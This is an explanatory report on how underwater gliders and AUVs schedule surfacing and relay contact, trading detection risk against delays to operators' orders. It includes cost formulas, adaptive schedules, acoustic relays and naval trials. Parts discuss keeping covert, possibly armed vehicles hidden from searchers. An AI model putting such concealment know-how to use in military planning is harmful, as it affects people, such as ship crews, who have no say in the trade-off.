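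### Dives that end below the surface

A Seaglider can skip some surfacings, using a setting that APL-UW calls $N_NOSURFACE. If it is 4, every dive whose number is divisible by four ends underwater at a chosen depth. If it is −4, only those dives reach the surface. The software does not accept 1, which would keep the glider underwater on every dive.

With five-hour dives and ten-minute windows, a setting of −4 reduces the glider's time at the surface from about 46 minutes a day to 12, but lengthens the gap between windows from 5 hours to 20. If a fault occurs at the start of a gap and the pilot's order misses the first window, the order arrives 40 hours and 10 minutes after the fault, instead of 10 hours and 10 minutes.

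The glider gets no GPS fix when a dive ends under water. An unexpected current of 13 centimetres a second, the strength that sbu01 estimated one evening in July, would carry it 2.3 kilometres off course in 5 hours and 9.4 kilometres in 20 hours. The glider may then surface somewhere the pilot meant to avoid.

With another setting, $CALL_NDIVES, the glider surfaces and takes a position fix after every dive but calls only after a chosen number of dives. This protects the glider from radio direction finding and keeps its navigation accurate, but ships and lookouts can still find it. With either setting, a recall can't reach the glider after a dive when it doesn't call. Even a stop time loaded in advance may take effect late, because the glider checks it only when it surfaces. Pilots also have to check how such settings combine, since some combinations could prevent contact altogether.

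### Comparing the options

| Option | What a searcher could detect | Data carried | Can an order arrive? | Is it confirmed? | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long satellite call | Vehicle and signal, for minutes | Tens of kilobytes | Yes, including a reply to the report | Yes | The call drops, or nobody reads the report in time |
| Burst message | Vehicle and a brief signal | A few hundred bytes per message | Yes, if already waiting | Yes, by a further message | A reply to the report comes too late |
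| Mast | Mast, wake and any signal | Depends on the radio | Yes | Yes | Waves cover the antenna |
| Towed antenna | Small buoy or cable, and any signal | Depends on the radio | Yes | Yes, if it can transmit | The cable snags, breaks or causes too much drag |
| Satellite broadcast, receiving only | Antenna, but no signal | Short orders, inward only | Yes | No | The vehicle misses the order and nobody knows |
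| Very low frequency, receiving only | Nothing above water | About 50 bits a second, inward only | Yes, near the surface | No | The vehicle is too deep or not listening |
| Released buoy with a delay | Buoy and signal, away from the vehicle | Files loaded beforehand, outward only | Not after release | No | The buoy fails after the vehicle has left |
| Chosen time, weather and place | The same, with fewer observers | Unchanged | Yes | Yes | Waiting or detours lengthen the gap |
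| Irregular schedule | The same, but harder to predict | Unchanged | Yes | Yes | The longest gap grows |
| Dive ending below the surface | Nothing above water | None | No | No | Position error grows and a recall has to wait |

An operator can combine several of these, for example by having a vehicle listen every four hours and report once a day. An order from shore to end the mission can then reach the vehicle within about four hours, but if a fault develops just after the daily report, nobody ashore will know for almost 24 hours. Listening more often would not shorten that delay, though allowing the vehicle to report faults outside the schedule could. O'Connell's patent allows for one such exception, in which the vehicle can send up its buoy for an unscheduled position fix if the measured depth disagrees with its stored chart. The planner has to choose these exceptions before launch, and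 each one is another occasion on which the vehicle can be detected.

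## Choosing how often to check in

Someone has to decide how long a vehicle may go without contact, whatever method it uses. A longer gap between check-ins gives other people fewer chances to find the vehicle, but orders take longer to reach it. A planner can work out most of this trade-off before launch.

### What the gap determines

If the window *W* is short compared with the gap *T*, a vehicle on a mission of length *M* surfaces about *M*/*T* times and spends a share *W*/(*T* + *W*) of the mission at the surface. Slocum gliders float for 5 to 10 minutes, according to *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders*. With a six-hour gap and a ten-minute window, a glider spends just under 3% of its time at the surface.

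An order ready *x* hours after the dive waits *T* − *x* hours. If an order is equally likely to be ready at any moment in the gap, the average wait is *T*/2. The longest wait is *T*, for an order that has just missed a window.

Both figures assume that the next transfer works. At the 89% success rate in the North Sea planner's preliminary trials, failed transfers would add about an eighth of a gap to the average wait. The wait would also have no upper limit, since any number of transfers in a row can fail.

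### A 30-day mission

If each surfacing on a 30-day mission with ten-minute windows has an independent 0.5% chance of detection, the chance of at least one detection in *n* surfacings is 1 − 0.995^*n*.

| Gap | Surfacings | Total time at the surface | Chance of detection | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 120 | 20 h | 45% | 3 h | 6 h |
| 24 hours | 30 | 5 h | 14% | 12 h | 24 h |
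| 72 hours | 10 | 1 h 40 min | 5% | 36 h | 72 h |

Lengthening the gap between check-ins brings diminishing returns. Going from 6 to 24 hours lowers the risk by 31 percentage points and adds 9 hours to the average wait. Going from 24 to 72 hours lowers the risk by only 9 more points and adds another 24 hours to the wait.

The 0.5% is illustrative, because the real figure depends on who is looking and with what. A more doubtful assumption is that the chance of being spotted at each surfacing is independent of the others. Suppose a patrol is searching on only one mission in ten, and on that mission has a 5% chance of spotting the vehicle each time it surfaces. The average chance per surfacing is still 0.5%, but the total risks for the three gaps become 10%, 8% and 4%. Going from 6 to 24 hours now lowers the risk by about two points instead of 31, for the same extra delay. A planner would then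 gain more by finding out where the patrol is than by adjusting the schedule.

The chance per surfacing may also rise with the time between surfacings. After three days under water, a vehicle has more data to send and a less accurate estimate of where it will surface.

### The cheapest gap

To choose between the rows of the table, a planner has to put a price on surfacing and a price on waiting. Let each surfacing cost *a*, so that surfacings cost *a*/*T* per hour of the mission. Let *b* be the cost of each hour of waiting, spread over the mission: the number of orders needed per hour, multiplied by the cost of delaying one of them by an hour. The average wait is *T*/2, so the total cost per hour is

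*a*/*T* + *bT*/2.

The first term falls as the gap grows and the second rises. The slope, −*a*/*T*² + *b*/2, is zero when

*T* = √(2*a*/*b*).

This gap between check-ins gives the smallest total loss, with surfacing and waiting each contributing half. Businesses use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

*Online Navigation Planning* gives some evidence on how often a research glider needs an order. It describes an earlier trial in which a system steered six gliders for 24 days and human pilots had to intervene 14 times, or about once every ten days for each glider. Every row in the next table assumes one order in ten days, and the prices are invented.

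| Vehicle | Cost of a surfacing | Cost of an hour's delay to an order | Cheapest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science glider | $4 | $50 | 6 hours |
| Covert vehicle | $100,000 | $50,000 | 31 hours |
| Covert vehicle, delay ten times as costly | $100,000 | $500,000 | 10 hours |
| Covert vehicle, delay a hundred times as costly | $100,000 | $5 million | 3 hours |

The glider's $4 covers a little energy, a few minutes of lost sampling and a very small risk of collision. The covert vehicle's $100,000 is the expected loss from a 0.5% chance of a detection that would cost its owner $20 million. The glider's result is close to what operators do only because the prices were chosen to be plausible.

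Rough estimates of *a* and *b* are good enough because the square root reduces the effect of errors in them. For example, the cost of a surfacing has to quadruple before the lowest-cost gap doubles. Even a gap twice or half as long as the lowest-cost one raises the total cost by only 25%.

The formula suits orders that people ashore initiate, such as a change of plan. When a pilot is answering a report and misses the first window, the average delay from the event to the order is about 3*T*/2, and the best gap between check-ins is about 58% of what the formula gives, or three and a half hours for the science glider.

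### Who sets the price of waiting

With science gliders, the same organisation loses vehicles if they surface too often and data if they surface too rarely. It can look up the value of both.

If an armed vehicle is detected, the operator bears most of the loss, but a late recall may harm the crew of a ship that the vehicle has wrongly identified. That crew has no say in the schedule. No measurement can settle what an hour of their risk is worth, yet the schedule depends heavily on it. In the last three rows of the table, the vehicle, the sea and the searchers are the same, but the gap between check-ins ranges from 31 hours to 3. An operator who sets *b* low will get a long gap that looks technically justified.

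The formula also treats ten one-hour delays as equal to one ten-hour delay, which is reasonable for lost data but not for a sinking. Some harm happens too fast for operators to stop it at a check-in, whatever practical gap they choose. If a vehicle takes 20 minutes from choosing a target to firing, a six-hour schedule has about a 6% chance of putting a window within those 20 minutes, and a daily schedule about 1%. For that kind of harm, restricting what the vehicle may do between windows matters far more than shortening the gap.

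A planner who does not want to trade harm against secrecy can set the longest acceptable wait as a limit, then use the formula only to choose among shorter gaps between check-ins.

### Limits from drift, energy and formation

Whatever the formula gives, the vehicle has to know roughly where it is. Teixeira, Dimarogonas and colleagues, in *Event-based Motion Coordination of Multiple Underwater Vehicles Under Disturbances*, use a simple rule for this. If the planner can accept a position error of ε, and unknown drift can push the vehicle no faster than γ, it should surface after a time

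*T* = ε/γ.

The error then cannot exceed ε. If the allowed error ε is 5 kilometres, a glider facing an unexpected current of up to 3 centimetres a second can stay down for 46 hours. The limit falls to 11 hours at 13 centimetres a second, and to under 6 hours at 25 centimetres a second, which is about the glider's own speed.

Uncertainty about the current usually matters more than error in the glider's own navigation. Rudnick and colleagues put the error in the Spray glider's distance through the water at about 4%, or 240 metres on a six-hour dive. *Instantaneous Planning, Control and Safety for Navigation in Unknown Underwater Spaces* (2026) notes that expensive inertial sensors or beacons installed on site can replace some GPS fixes. A vehicle travelling at three knots with an error of 0.1% of the distance would take 180 hours to be one kilometre out, so navigation would hardly limit the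 time between check-ins.

The guarantee holds only if the drift speed stays within γ, and drift speed in the ocean has no strict maximum. If the drift follows a normal distribution, Teixeira and colleagues calculate that a bound of three standard deviations holds 98.9% of the time. Over 30 independent dives, the chance that at least one exceeds the bound would be 28%.

Energy use is mainly a reason to avoid very short gaps between calls. Suppose a deep glider draws 1 watt submerged and uses an extra 1.2 kilojoules for each call, based on sbu01's four-minute call at 6 watts. Calling every hour would cut its endurance by a quarter, every six hours by about 5%, and once a day by just over 1%. Beyond about six hours, a longer gap saves hardly any energy unless the vehicle also dives less, as the Spray that had lost its tail fin did.

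Vehicles in formation face another limit on the time between check-ins. Sims (2016), in *Communication Dependent Control of Multi-Vehicle Formations*, considers vehicles that avoid acoustic messages to stay hidden and surface to exchange positions instead. Between surfacings, each vehicle steers by its neighbours' last known positions. If the gap is short, the vehicles follow jagged paths and get into formation a little late. If it is too long, they keep overshooting and never settle into formation.

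### Surfacing when the data are worth it

With a fixed gap, the vehicle checks in as often on a quiet day as in an emergency. One alternative is to base the schedule on the value of information, meaning how useful the data are to the people waiting for them, which falls as the data get older.

The formula for the best gap applies roughly here. If a vehicle gathers data worth *v* per hour, and undelivered data lose a fraction *k* of their value each hour, a short gap of *T* hours loses about *vkT*/2 per hour on average. So *vk* replaces *b*, and the best gap is √(2*a*/(*vk*)). A vehicle that starts gathering data four times as valuable as usual should halve its gap.

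*Optimizing Resurfacing Schedules To Maximize Value Of Information In Uwsns* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2016) plans when an AUV should surface as it collects recordings from underwater sensors in a set order. Surfacing once at the end of the route is enough if the data are not urgent, but it is better to surface several times along the way if they lose value quickly. The team looks for a good schedule with a genetic algorithm, which scores many trial schedules and combines the better ones.

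An AUV can also choose its route as it goes. In the system designed by Basagni, Bölöni and colleagues, in *Maximizing the Value of Sensed Information in Underwater Wireless Sensor Networks*, sensors send it short acoustic messages about the value of what they are recording. The AUV heads for sensor A rather than B if

*V*_A/*t*_A ≥ *V*_B/*t*_B,

where *V* is the value it could deliver and *t* is the total time needed to reach the sensor, collect the data and deliver them at the surface. It then surfaces, sends the data and chooses again.

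The rule has no mathematical guarantee, so the team compared it with the best possible route. They simulated 12 hours of video surveillance by 4 to 12 sensors in an area of 2 by 3 kilometres. A solver given every event in advance took between a few hours and a few days to find the best route. The rule ran in seconds and delivered 80 to 87.5% of the best route's value. An AUV that visited the sensors in a fixed order delivered at least 75% less value than the rule.

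That last comparison is weak evidence about when to surface, because both AUVs surfaced after every visit. The gain came from choosing the right sensor and the right data. Surfacing also had little downside, because the sensors were at most 100 metres down, about a minute from the surface at the AUV's speed, and the simulation included no penalty for being seen.

A vehicle working at 5,500 metres needs about six hours to surface and return, assuming a speed of half a metre a second, and it collects nothing from the seabed during the trip. Surfacing more often can therefore delay reports as well as speed them up. Zheng and Wu choose how many times and where the vehicle surfaces to minimise the average reporting delay. *Minimizing deep sea data collection delay with autonomous underwater vehicles* (Zheng, Wang and Wu, 2017) also schedules several AUVs together.

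All these methods assign a value to the data a vehicle sends but not to the orders it might receive, so a vehicle with no interesting data would stay underwater even if its pilot badly wanted to reach it.

### Surfacing when the predicted error reaches a bound

A vehicle can also surface when it may no longer be doing its job well enough. Teixeira and colleagues' drift rule becomes adaptive if the vehicle measures how far it drifted on each dive and updates γ before the next. After a dive through calm water, it can stay down longer on the next one.

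They tested this in a simulation of five vehicles that had to move 500 metres in 100 seconds with an allowed error of 10 metres. The vehicles surfaced every 4 or 6.7 seconds, depending on the drift bound, so the simulation checked the mathematics but did not represent a realistic mission. It also showed that surfacing less often left the vehicles with fewer measurements for estimating the drift.

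*Cooperative Localization for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2023), a review, describes other schemes that apply a similar threshold to a group of vehicles. When one vehicle's position becomes too uncertain, it surfaces to get a fix. In one scheme, it then stays still and acts as a beacon for the others.

Coordinating a group is harder when the vehicles surface at different times, because one cannot call another that is submerged. Cameron Nowzari and George Pappas proposed that the vehicles leave messages on a shared server, or "cloud", and that each use those messages to work out when to surface next. In theory, their first version could require infinitely many surfacings in a finite time. Bowman, Nowzari and Pappas (2017) fixed this flaw in *Coordination of multi-agent systems via asynchronous cloud communication*.

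In this version, each vehicle leaves its position, its velocity, the time it will next surface and a "promise", a limit on its speed after that. Suppose vehicles A and B are trying to meet. At noon A surfaces and receives B's information: B is 10 kilometres ahead, will stay still until 14:00, and will then travel at no more than 2 kilometres an hour. A sets off towards B at 1 kilometre an hour. At 14:00 they are 8 kilometres apart. B might then head towards A at 2 kilometres an hour, so they could meet as early as 16:40. After that, A might be moving away from B without detecting it.

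A could surface at 16:40 to be certain of never moving the wrong way, or stay down until about 21:00, the last moment when its progress before 16:40 would still outweigh the worst that could have happened since. A setting between 0 and 1 determines when in that range it surfaces. Lower values bring the vehicles together faster but require more surfacings.

Bowman and colleagues prove that the vehicles will converge on the same position as long as information can pass between any two of them, directly or through others. In a simulation of five vehicles, the method needed far fewer surfacings than a fixed schedule to converge at a similar rate. With a different setting for the promises, it needed about as many surfacings but converged faster. But the simulation had no currents, and its vehicles predicted each other's positions exactly and exchanged data instantly. At sea, vehicles might need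 some of the saved surfacings to correct for drift.

The method in *Cloud-Supported Formation Control of Second-Order Multi-Agent Systems*, by Adaldo, Liuzza and colleagues, allows for disturbances and for vehicles that take time to change speed. Each time a vehicle surfaces, it calculates how far its planned steering could end up from the ideal, given drift, outdated information and whatever its neighbours might do after they next surface. It schedules its next contact for when that worst-case error reaches a threshold. The threshold can start high and fall as the formation takes shape.

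Adaldo and colleagues prove that the formation error stays bounded and that there is always a minimum time between contacts. If the disturbances die away and the threshold shrinks slowly enough, the error goes to zero. They ran two simulations with four vehicles, which contacted the server less and less often as the formation settled. In the first simulation, the error appears to have stayed below 1, much lower than the long-run bound of about 5 that the formula gives for the same settings. A planner who relied on the bound alone would probably have the vehicles surface more often than necessary.

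More recently, Zhong, Rossi and Shell's *Planning for Actively Synchronized Multi-Robot Systems* explicitly accounts for the burden of each check-in. Its example is two gliders that must stay a set distance apart. At each check-in, the gliders look up their current error in a precalculated table, which gives each one its next few moves. The number of moves determines when they check in again. A program builds the table by comparing a fixed penalty for checking in with the expected penalty for moving without doing so, including the effect on later decisions. The gliders get fewer moves before the next check-in when they are close to an unacceptable error than when they have room to spare.

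The team tested the method on two small wheeled robots that had to stop and look for each other to check in. Allowing up to four moves between check-ins instead of three raised the computing time from about one minute to 20 minutes. The program chose four only in extreme positions, so the team kept the limit at three. The trial shows that two robots can follow such a schedule without a central controller, but it couldn't test how well the method copes with ocean currents or failed satellite calls.

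### What people lose when the vehicle chooses the time

A pilot who doesn't know when a vehicle will surface can't plan to be awake for it, or tell a late vehicle from a lost one. The cloud methods largely avoid this problem, because each vehicle leaves the time of its next surfacing on the server before it dives, where a pilot could read it. A vehicle that decides to surface only after it has dived, for example because it has just recorded something valuable, can't leave a time in advance.

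Uneven gaps also lengthen the average wait, even if the number of surfacings stays the same. Suppose a vehicle alternates between gaps of 2 and 22 hours. An order is eleven times as likely to become ready during a long gap as during a short one, so the average wait is just over 10 hours, compared with 6 hours if every gap were 12 hours. A planner who compares an adaptive schedule with a fixed one by counting surfacings will miss the longer wait.

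The promises in Bowman and colleagues' method also restrict the pilot. A vehicle that has promised to stay below a certain speed must keep to that limit until all its neighbours have surfaced and read a new promise. If a pilot ordered it to hurry away from danger, it would have to disobey or break the promise the others had used to set their courses.

The most serious drawback is that the vehicle times its contacts to suit its own task. A vehicle that is exactly on course and predicts only a small error does not need to surface. But the pilot may want to recall it because a ceasefire has begun or because the mission was a mistake, and neither would affect the vehicle's estimate of its error. If that estimate is wrongly low, it can also delay the surfacing that would reveal the mistake.

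If a vehicle and all its neighbours have stopped at the same position, Bowman and colleagues' rule never schedules the vehicle to surface again, even if others in the group are still far away. The team had to add a maximum time under water so that information could keep spreading.

People can use the same kind of limit to keep control of the schedule. If they set the maximum gap at 12 hours and let the vehicle surface earlier but not later, no order waits more than 12 hours for a window, whatever the vehicle calculates. But a covert vehicle must then surface at least twice a day, even when it has nothing to report or correct. At the illustrative 0.5% risk of detection per surfacing, 60 check-ins in a month would carry a 26% chance of detection.

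## Meeting a relay instead of surfacing

A vehicle that must be within reach of orders every 12 hours can meet a relay node under water instead of surfacing. The relay collects the vehicle's report, passes it on and brings back orders. But the pilot then depends on two machines being in the right place at the right time.

### From the agreed place to the parting

The vehicle and the relay both need a meeting place, a time and a rule for how long to wait, and the vehicle needs them before it goes out of contact. The meeting place is a circle, as wide as the modems' range allows. Hamilton, Holdcroft and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable Underwater Networks*, modelled acoustic links in a shallow part of the North Sea. The range was only about 1 to 1.8 kilometres in July, when warm surface water bends sound down towards the seabed, and mostly longer in January. An unexpected current of 13 centimetres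 a second would carry a working glider 2.8 kilometres off course in six hours, far enough to miss a July meeting.

A surface relay is already visible, so it makes sense for the relay to call first and for the approaching vehicle to listen silently until it hears the call. The two then have to identify each other. Hamilton and colleagues make this a top priority, since a vehicle that answered any call could follow an impostor. In one common method, each side sends a random number and checks that the other returns it scrambled with a secret key. An opponent who replays a recording of an old meeting will then give the wrong answer because the numbers have changed.

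The vehicle next sends its status report, and the relay forwards it to the pilot. If the pilot needs forty minutes to decide, the vehicle can circle underwater near the relay and receive the order at the same meeting, without being exposed at the surface while it waits. It confirms the order, receives the place and time of the next meeting, and leaves. Both sides need a fallback plan loaded before launch in case the link fails before the next meeting is settled.

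The vehicle or the relay will often be late. An AUV travelling 10 kilometres at 1 metre a second, with a current that could add or subtract a quarter of that speed, could take anything from 2 hours 13 minutes to 3 hours 42 minutes. The planner can set the meeting for the slowest case and have the vehicle wait if it arrives early. If the waiting time runs out, the vehicle can try a second agreed place, carry on until the next meeting, or surface. According to Hamilton and colleagues, vehicles hunting mines or submarines usually abort after a set period of silence and return to a safe point. Under that rule, a relay delayed by rough weather can end a mission that was going well.

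### Sound or light

Acoustic modems have a longer range than optical modems but send data more slowly. The acoustic modems in *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) had a maximum range of 3,500 metres and a top rate of 13.9 kilobits a second. Hamilton and colleagues give a rate of about 10 megabits a second for an off-the-shelf optical modem. Light fades within tens of metres in murky water, and beyond a couple of hundred metres sound is the only choice.

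The table compares a 20-byte recall order with a 1-megabyte report, using those rates.

| | Sound at 3.5 km | Light at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first bit arrives | 2.3 s | Negligible |
| Recall order | 2.3 s | Under a thousandth of a second |
| Recall order and a short reply | 4.7 s | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 1-megabyte report | 9 min 38 s | 0.8 s |

The acoustic figures are for the best case. If noise and echoes cut the rate to 1 kilobit a second, the report takes 2 hours 13 minutes, but the recall order still arrives in about two and a half seconds. A working link is therefore enough for a recall, even if it is slow.

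Waiting for replies can slow a long report more than the data rate does. If the vehicle sends the megabyte in 1,000 packets and waits for an acknowledgement after each, the report takes about 87 minutes at 3.5 kilometres, because each packet takes 0.6 seconds to send and its acknowledgement arrives 4.7 seconds later. At 500 metres, the report takes 21 minutes. Sending many packets before waiting for a reply avoids most of this delay, but the modem has to keep track of which ones to repeat.

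Even so, an acoustic link at its top rate is much faster than gliders' satellite calls. The glider Redwing sent about 130 bytes a second by satellite, so a megabyte would take more than two hours. A relay with room for a bigger antenna and battery can forward the same megabyte in about a minute.

Moving close enough to send data by light is worthwhile only for large files. A vehicle 3 kilometres away, travelling at 1 metre a second, needs 50 minutes to reach the relay. In that time it could have sent about 5 megabytes from where it was, using sound at the top rate.

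### Buoys, surface craft, seabed units and couriers

The simplest relay is a moored buoy with a satellite antenna above the water and an acoustic modem below. Its position hardly changes, so a vehicle can find it without arranging a meeting time. Anyone else who finds the buoy can also watch it for as long as they like.

A surface craft can go to the vehicle instead, or follow it. Wave-powered craft suit this because they can stay out for months. Liquid Robotics' *Real-time Seabed to Space Connectivity* describes how the company's Wave Gliders collected data by sound from more than 50 pressure sensors on the seabed at two of Shell's fields in the Gulf of Mexico. This is good evidence that surface craft can collect data routinely, but the sensors were stationary and didn't need new instructions.

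A relay on the seabed has nothing showing above the water, but it needs its own link to the pilot, such as a cable or a chain of other relays leading to a surface gateway. The US Navy's Seaweb project, which began in the 1990s, built such chains. Strachan (2026), in *Forward…from the Seaweb*, counts about fifty experiments at sea, in water up to 300 metres deep, including links with submerged submarines and uncrewed vehicles. An order spends only about 20 seconds travelling across ten hops of 3 kilometres, so lost messages are a bigger problem than delay from distance. If each hop succeeds 90% of the time and nothing repeats a lost message, only 35% of orders get through all ten.

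The relay can also be another underwater vehicle, which collects a message in one place and carries it to another. Hamilton and colleagues call this a data mule, and give the time it takes as

*T* = *T*_hail + *T*_approach + *T*_upload + *T*_transit + *T*_download.

Suppose the courier starts 2 kilometres from the sender, has to carry the data 5 kilometres further, and travels at 1 metre a second. The two journeys take 1 hour 57 minutes. Uploading and downloading a megabyte by light adds less than two seconds, so the average rate is about 1.1 kilobits a second, a twelfth of the acoustic modem's best rate. For a gigabyte, the same trip averages about 930 kilobits a second, which no acoustic link could approach. A courier is a poor way to stop a vehicle, because even a short recall order would take nearly two hours to arrive.

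The sender commands the courier during the approach and stays in contact with it after the upload until another node can take over. Without this handover, the courier could spend part of the trip with nobody able to redirect it. Nicholson (2004), in *Autonomous Optimal Rendezvous of Underwater Vehicles*, demonstrated meetings at sea with ARIES, an AUV at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Survey vehicles requested a meeting by sound, and ARIES replanned its route to reach them so they could use a fast short-range link.

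### Mine hunters that meet on schedule

Vehicles can also arrange meetings among themselves. In *Synchronous rendezvous technique for multi-vehicle mine countermeasure operations*, Yordanova and Griffiths (2015) proposed that mine-hunting vehicles meet at a series of planned points. *Results from the Robocademy ITN* (Valdenegro-Toro, De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues, 2019) summarises how Yordanova developed the method.

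In their example, three AUVs each search their own strip of seabed near the shore. They meet, share the positions of anything that looks like a mine, and divide the work again. One vehicle takes a short route back to inspect the suspicious objects while the other two search new ground. The expected length of the inspection determines when all three meet next, and the two searchers plan strips they can finish by then. If the meeting place has a link to an operator, the meetings also give the operator a regular chance to check the vehicles.

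The vehicles lose search time to travelling and waiting. If one of the three is half an hour late, the other two lose an hour of searching between them. In Yordanova's numerical simulations, the method handled work that emerged during the mission better than a plan with fixed tasks did. She also checked the method using trial data and experiments in a robotics software framework. These results support the scheduling logic, but they are weaker evidence of how often real vehicles would find each other in a strong tide.

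The timing rule would make the operator wait longest when the vehicles had found the most objects. If each inspection takes 15 minutes, four suspicious objects put the next meeting an hour away, and twenty put it five hours away. A maximum gap between meetings would fix this problem, but the vehicles would have to break off some inspections.

### Orders that reached a vehicle

Several trials have relayed orders to a submerged vehicle through a surface craft. Naval Today's *US naval oceanographers test UUV communication capabilities* describes a U.S. Navy trial in which a catamaran made from kayaks passed status updates and redirection commands between a REMUS 100 AUV and a shore station in Mississippi, using a satellite link to reach the shore. Engineers at the test site still supervised for safety and checked that commands got through, though Ben Gordon, one of the trial's engineers, expected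 this to become almost unnecessary.

Robb and colleagues give more detail about a trial in a Scottish sea loch. An operator on shore sent a start command by WiFi to a small surface craft, which passed it by sound to an AUV. The AUV then surveyed the seabed while the operator followed its progress and asked about it through a chat program. This took six days of trials over about six weeks. The team had built the chat software around a simulator whose vehicles were always in WiFi range, so it worked poorly when a real vehicle moved in and out of range. The relay craft also needed its own laptop and control software, so the shore team had a second vehicle to look after.

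Later trials used larger craft and more partners. The AUKUS countries (Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and Japan used sound to assign tasks to an underwater vehicle, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test underwater autonomous systems*. Riviera reports that an uncrewed surface vessel launched and commanded a Slocum glider in the Atlantic as part of a Royal Navy programme. The American shipbuilder HII linked a REMUS to an operations centre through its ROMULUS 7 surface craft and called the test a success, according to NextGen Defense. None of these accounts includes the number of orders that failed to arrive, the figure a planner would most want.

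The best sign of reliability comes from Singapore, where a university laboratory has run an AUV and its acoustic link for more than a year among snapping shrimp, strong currents and bubbles from passing ships. Marine Technology News' *Subnero Acoustic Modems Supported in OceanScan MST's LAUV* (2026) reports that the link gave dependable command and control throughout. But this is an announcement by the modem's maker, and "dependable" could describe a wide range of failure rates.

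In June 2026, companies and researchers demonstrated several kinds of relay together at Plymouth, in south-west England. A surface craft tracked and controlled a small ecoSUB AUV and collected data from an instrument on the seabed, according to Laursen (2026) in *Comms and Control*. Marine Technology News' *UK Subsea Trials Site Completes First Major Test* (2026) describes visitors watching the vehicles' tracks in a control room ashore. Two AUVs also navigated at the same time using only a group of seabed nodes.

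Each of these nodes can also hold an ecoSUB in a launch tube, asleep for long periods, until a sound signal or another trigger wakes it. The vehicle then swims out and gets its position from the node at up to 600 metres, so it doesn't need to surface for GPS. The makers demonstrated the launch in 2025. At the June event in Plymouth, at least some of the vehicles entered the water from a survey ship, so that event is better evidence for the navigation than for the launch. Four nodes with a range of 600 metres cover at most 4.5 square kilometres, although the makers say a network of four extends to wide areas.

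The following month, L3Harris tested an acoustic relay called Rock Lobster with US Navy systems at RIMPAC 2026, a large naval exercise off Hawaii. The relay worked alongside Lightfish, an Australian uncrewed surface craft. *L3Harris' "Rock Lobster" Acoustic Communications System Advances AUKUS Undersea Warfare Capabilities* (2026), the company's own account in Seapower Magazine, describes a successful test of equipment from different countries. It gives no range or data rate and does not mention any order that changed what a vehicle was doing.

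### Networks still in preparation

These trials all connected particular vehicles to particular relays, but NATO wants any member's vehicle to be able to use any member's network. Its Allied Underwater Battlespace Mission Network is a set of common standards, protocols and security rules for this. A group of companies led by Saab announced in November 2026 that it had finished the first phase (Tringham, 2026, *MANGROVE Completes Phase 1 of NATO Underwater Network Plan*). The phase produced a report of more than 600 pages and a software model, which the 12 countries paying for the work are now reviewing. The result brings together existing NATO standards and lets each country choose its own equipment.

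The first test at sea should take place in July 2027 during Task Force X, an exercise in the Arctic. The location and commercial terms were still unconfirmed in November. Warsight's *AUWB-MN* (2026) lists the steps planned before then: activities off Norway in late November and February, then an anti-submarine exercise in May. The group had earlier aimed for an exercise in September 2026 (Scott, *NATO looks to enable an 'Internet of Things' for unmanned ASW*), so the July date may slip too.

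If the network works, a vehicle could check in through the nearest allied relay, shortening the gap between check-ins without adding hardware to the vehicle. Common standards can't make sound travel further in July, though, and they make it more important to decide in advance whose orders the vehicle should accept.

The US Navy is at an earlier stage with its own project, NEREUS. In February 2026 it asked industry for prototypes that would add routing to acoustic modems already in service, so that messages could pass through several vehicles and sensors instead of over a single link. Replies were due by 19 February, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy eyes extended subsea network to link up its arsenal* (2026). Ten months later, Strachan could not find out what had become of the request.

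Laursen reports that Florida Atlantic University and the company Hydromea have a million-dollar grant to combine sound and light in one modem. It would send orders by sound and, once the vehicles were close, bulk data by light. The modem is still a goal and has not been tested at sea.

### What a searcher can look for instead

A relay moves the exposed antenna off the vehicle. Whether this helps depends on what an opponent can infer from finding the relay. If an AUV is within 3.5 kilometres of a buoy, it is somewhere in a circle of about 11 square nautical miles, which an aircraft searching 200 square nautical miles an hour could cover in three and a half minutes. Between meetings, the vehicle could be almost anywhere. An opponent who finds a buoy that floats in one place for months can infer roughly where meetings happen but not when, whereas a surface craft that arrives an hour before each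 meeting also reveals the timing.

The operator can respond by putting out more relays than the vehicle needs, or by using craft that have another reason to be there, such as collecting ocean data. These measures make finding a relay less useful, though they don't hide it. Losing a relay may also cost less than losing an XLUUV.

Other people can hear acoustic signals under water. As with radio, an eavesdropper can take a bearing on a signal too weak or distorted to decode, so a modem may be detectable well beyond its working range. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that vehicles use a model of the local water to choose depths from which less sound escapes the network's area. Sending less data also helps. When Wave Gliders linked submerged AUVs with operators in a demonstration for the US Navy, the companies sent less data to shorten transmissions, according to Ocean News' *Integer Technologies,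 Bedrock Ocean & Liquid Robotics Demo Autonomous Undersea Systems*.

Hamilton and colleagues describe an earlier scheme in which the vehicle reports only its arrival at navigation checkpoints as long as its measurements match the forecast. If they don't match, it sends a priority message, and people ashore decide whether to change the mission. If the vehicle floods, though, the pilot will find out only when it fails to report its arrival at a checkpoint.

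Light signals are much harder to intercept than sound, because an eavesdropper would have to be almost as close as the relay. Interception is still possible, since two vehicles usually need sound to find each other first.

### When the relay or the controlling ship is lost

If six vehicles each have a satellite antenna with a 5% chance of failing during a month, an average of 0.3 vehicles will lose contact, and the chance of losing all six is negligible. If all six instead rely on one relay with the same 5% chance of failing, the average is still 0.3, but a failure cuts off the whole group at once. A second relay would reduce that risk to 0.25% if the relays failed independently. The two might not fail independently, because a single storm or attacker could remove both.

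A planner can use the relay as the normal route and keep the satellite as a backup. If the relay fails, the vehicles can surface to make contact, which gives up concealment but preserves control. This backup isn't available if the vehicles lack a satellite antenna or are forbidden to surface.

Losing the ship that commands the vehicles is a different problem, because messages may still get through when nobody has the authority to send them. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised this problem in November 2026, a month after the US Navy first sent an uncrewed surface vessel to sea with an aircraft carrier's escort group. The navy has not disclosed what the vessel carries, though the acting navy secretary spoke of "having more guns out there". Because that vessel is on the surface, another ship might reach it by radio within minutes. A submerged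 vehicle whose controlling ship had sunk would carry on until its next scheduled meeting. If nothing met it there, it would have no way to determine whether the ship was late, out of range or gone.

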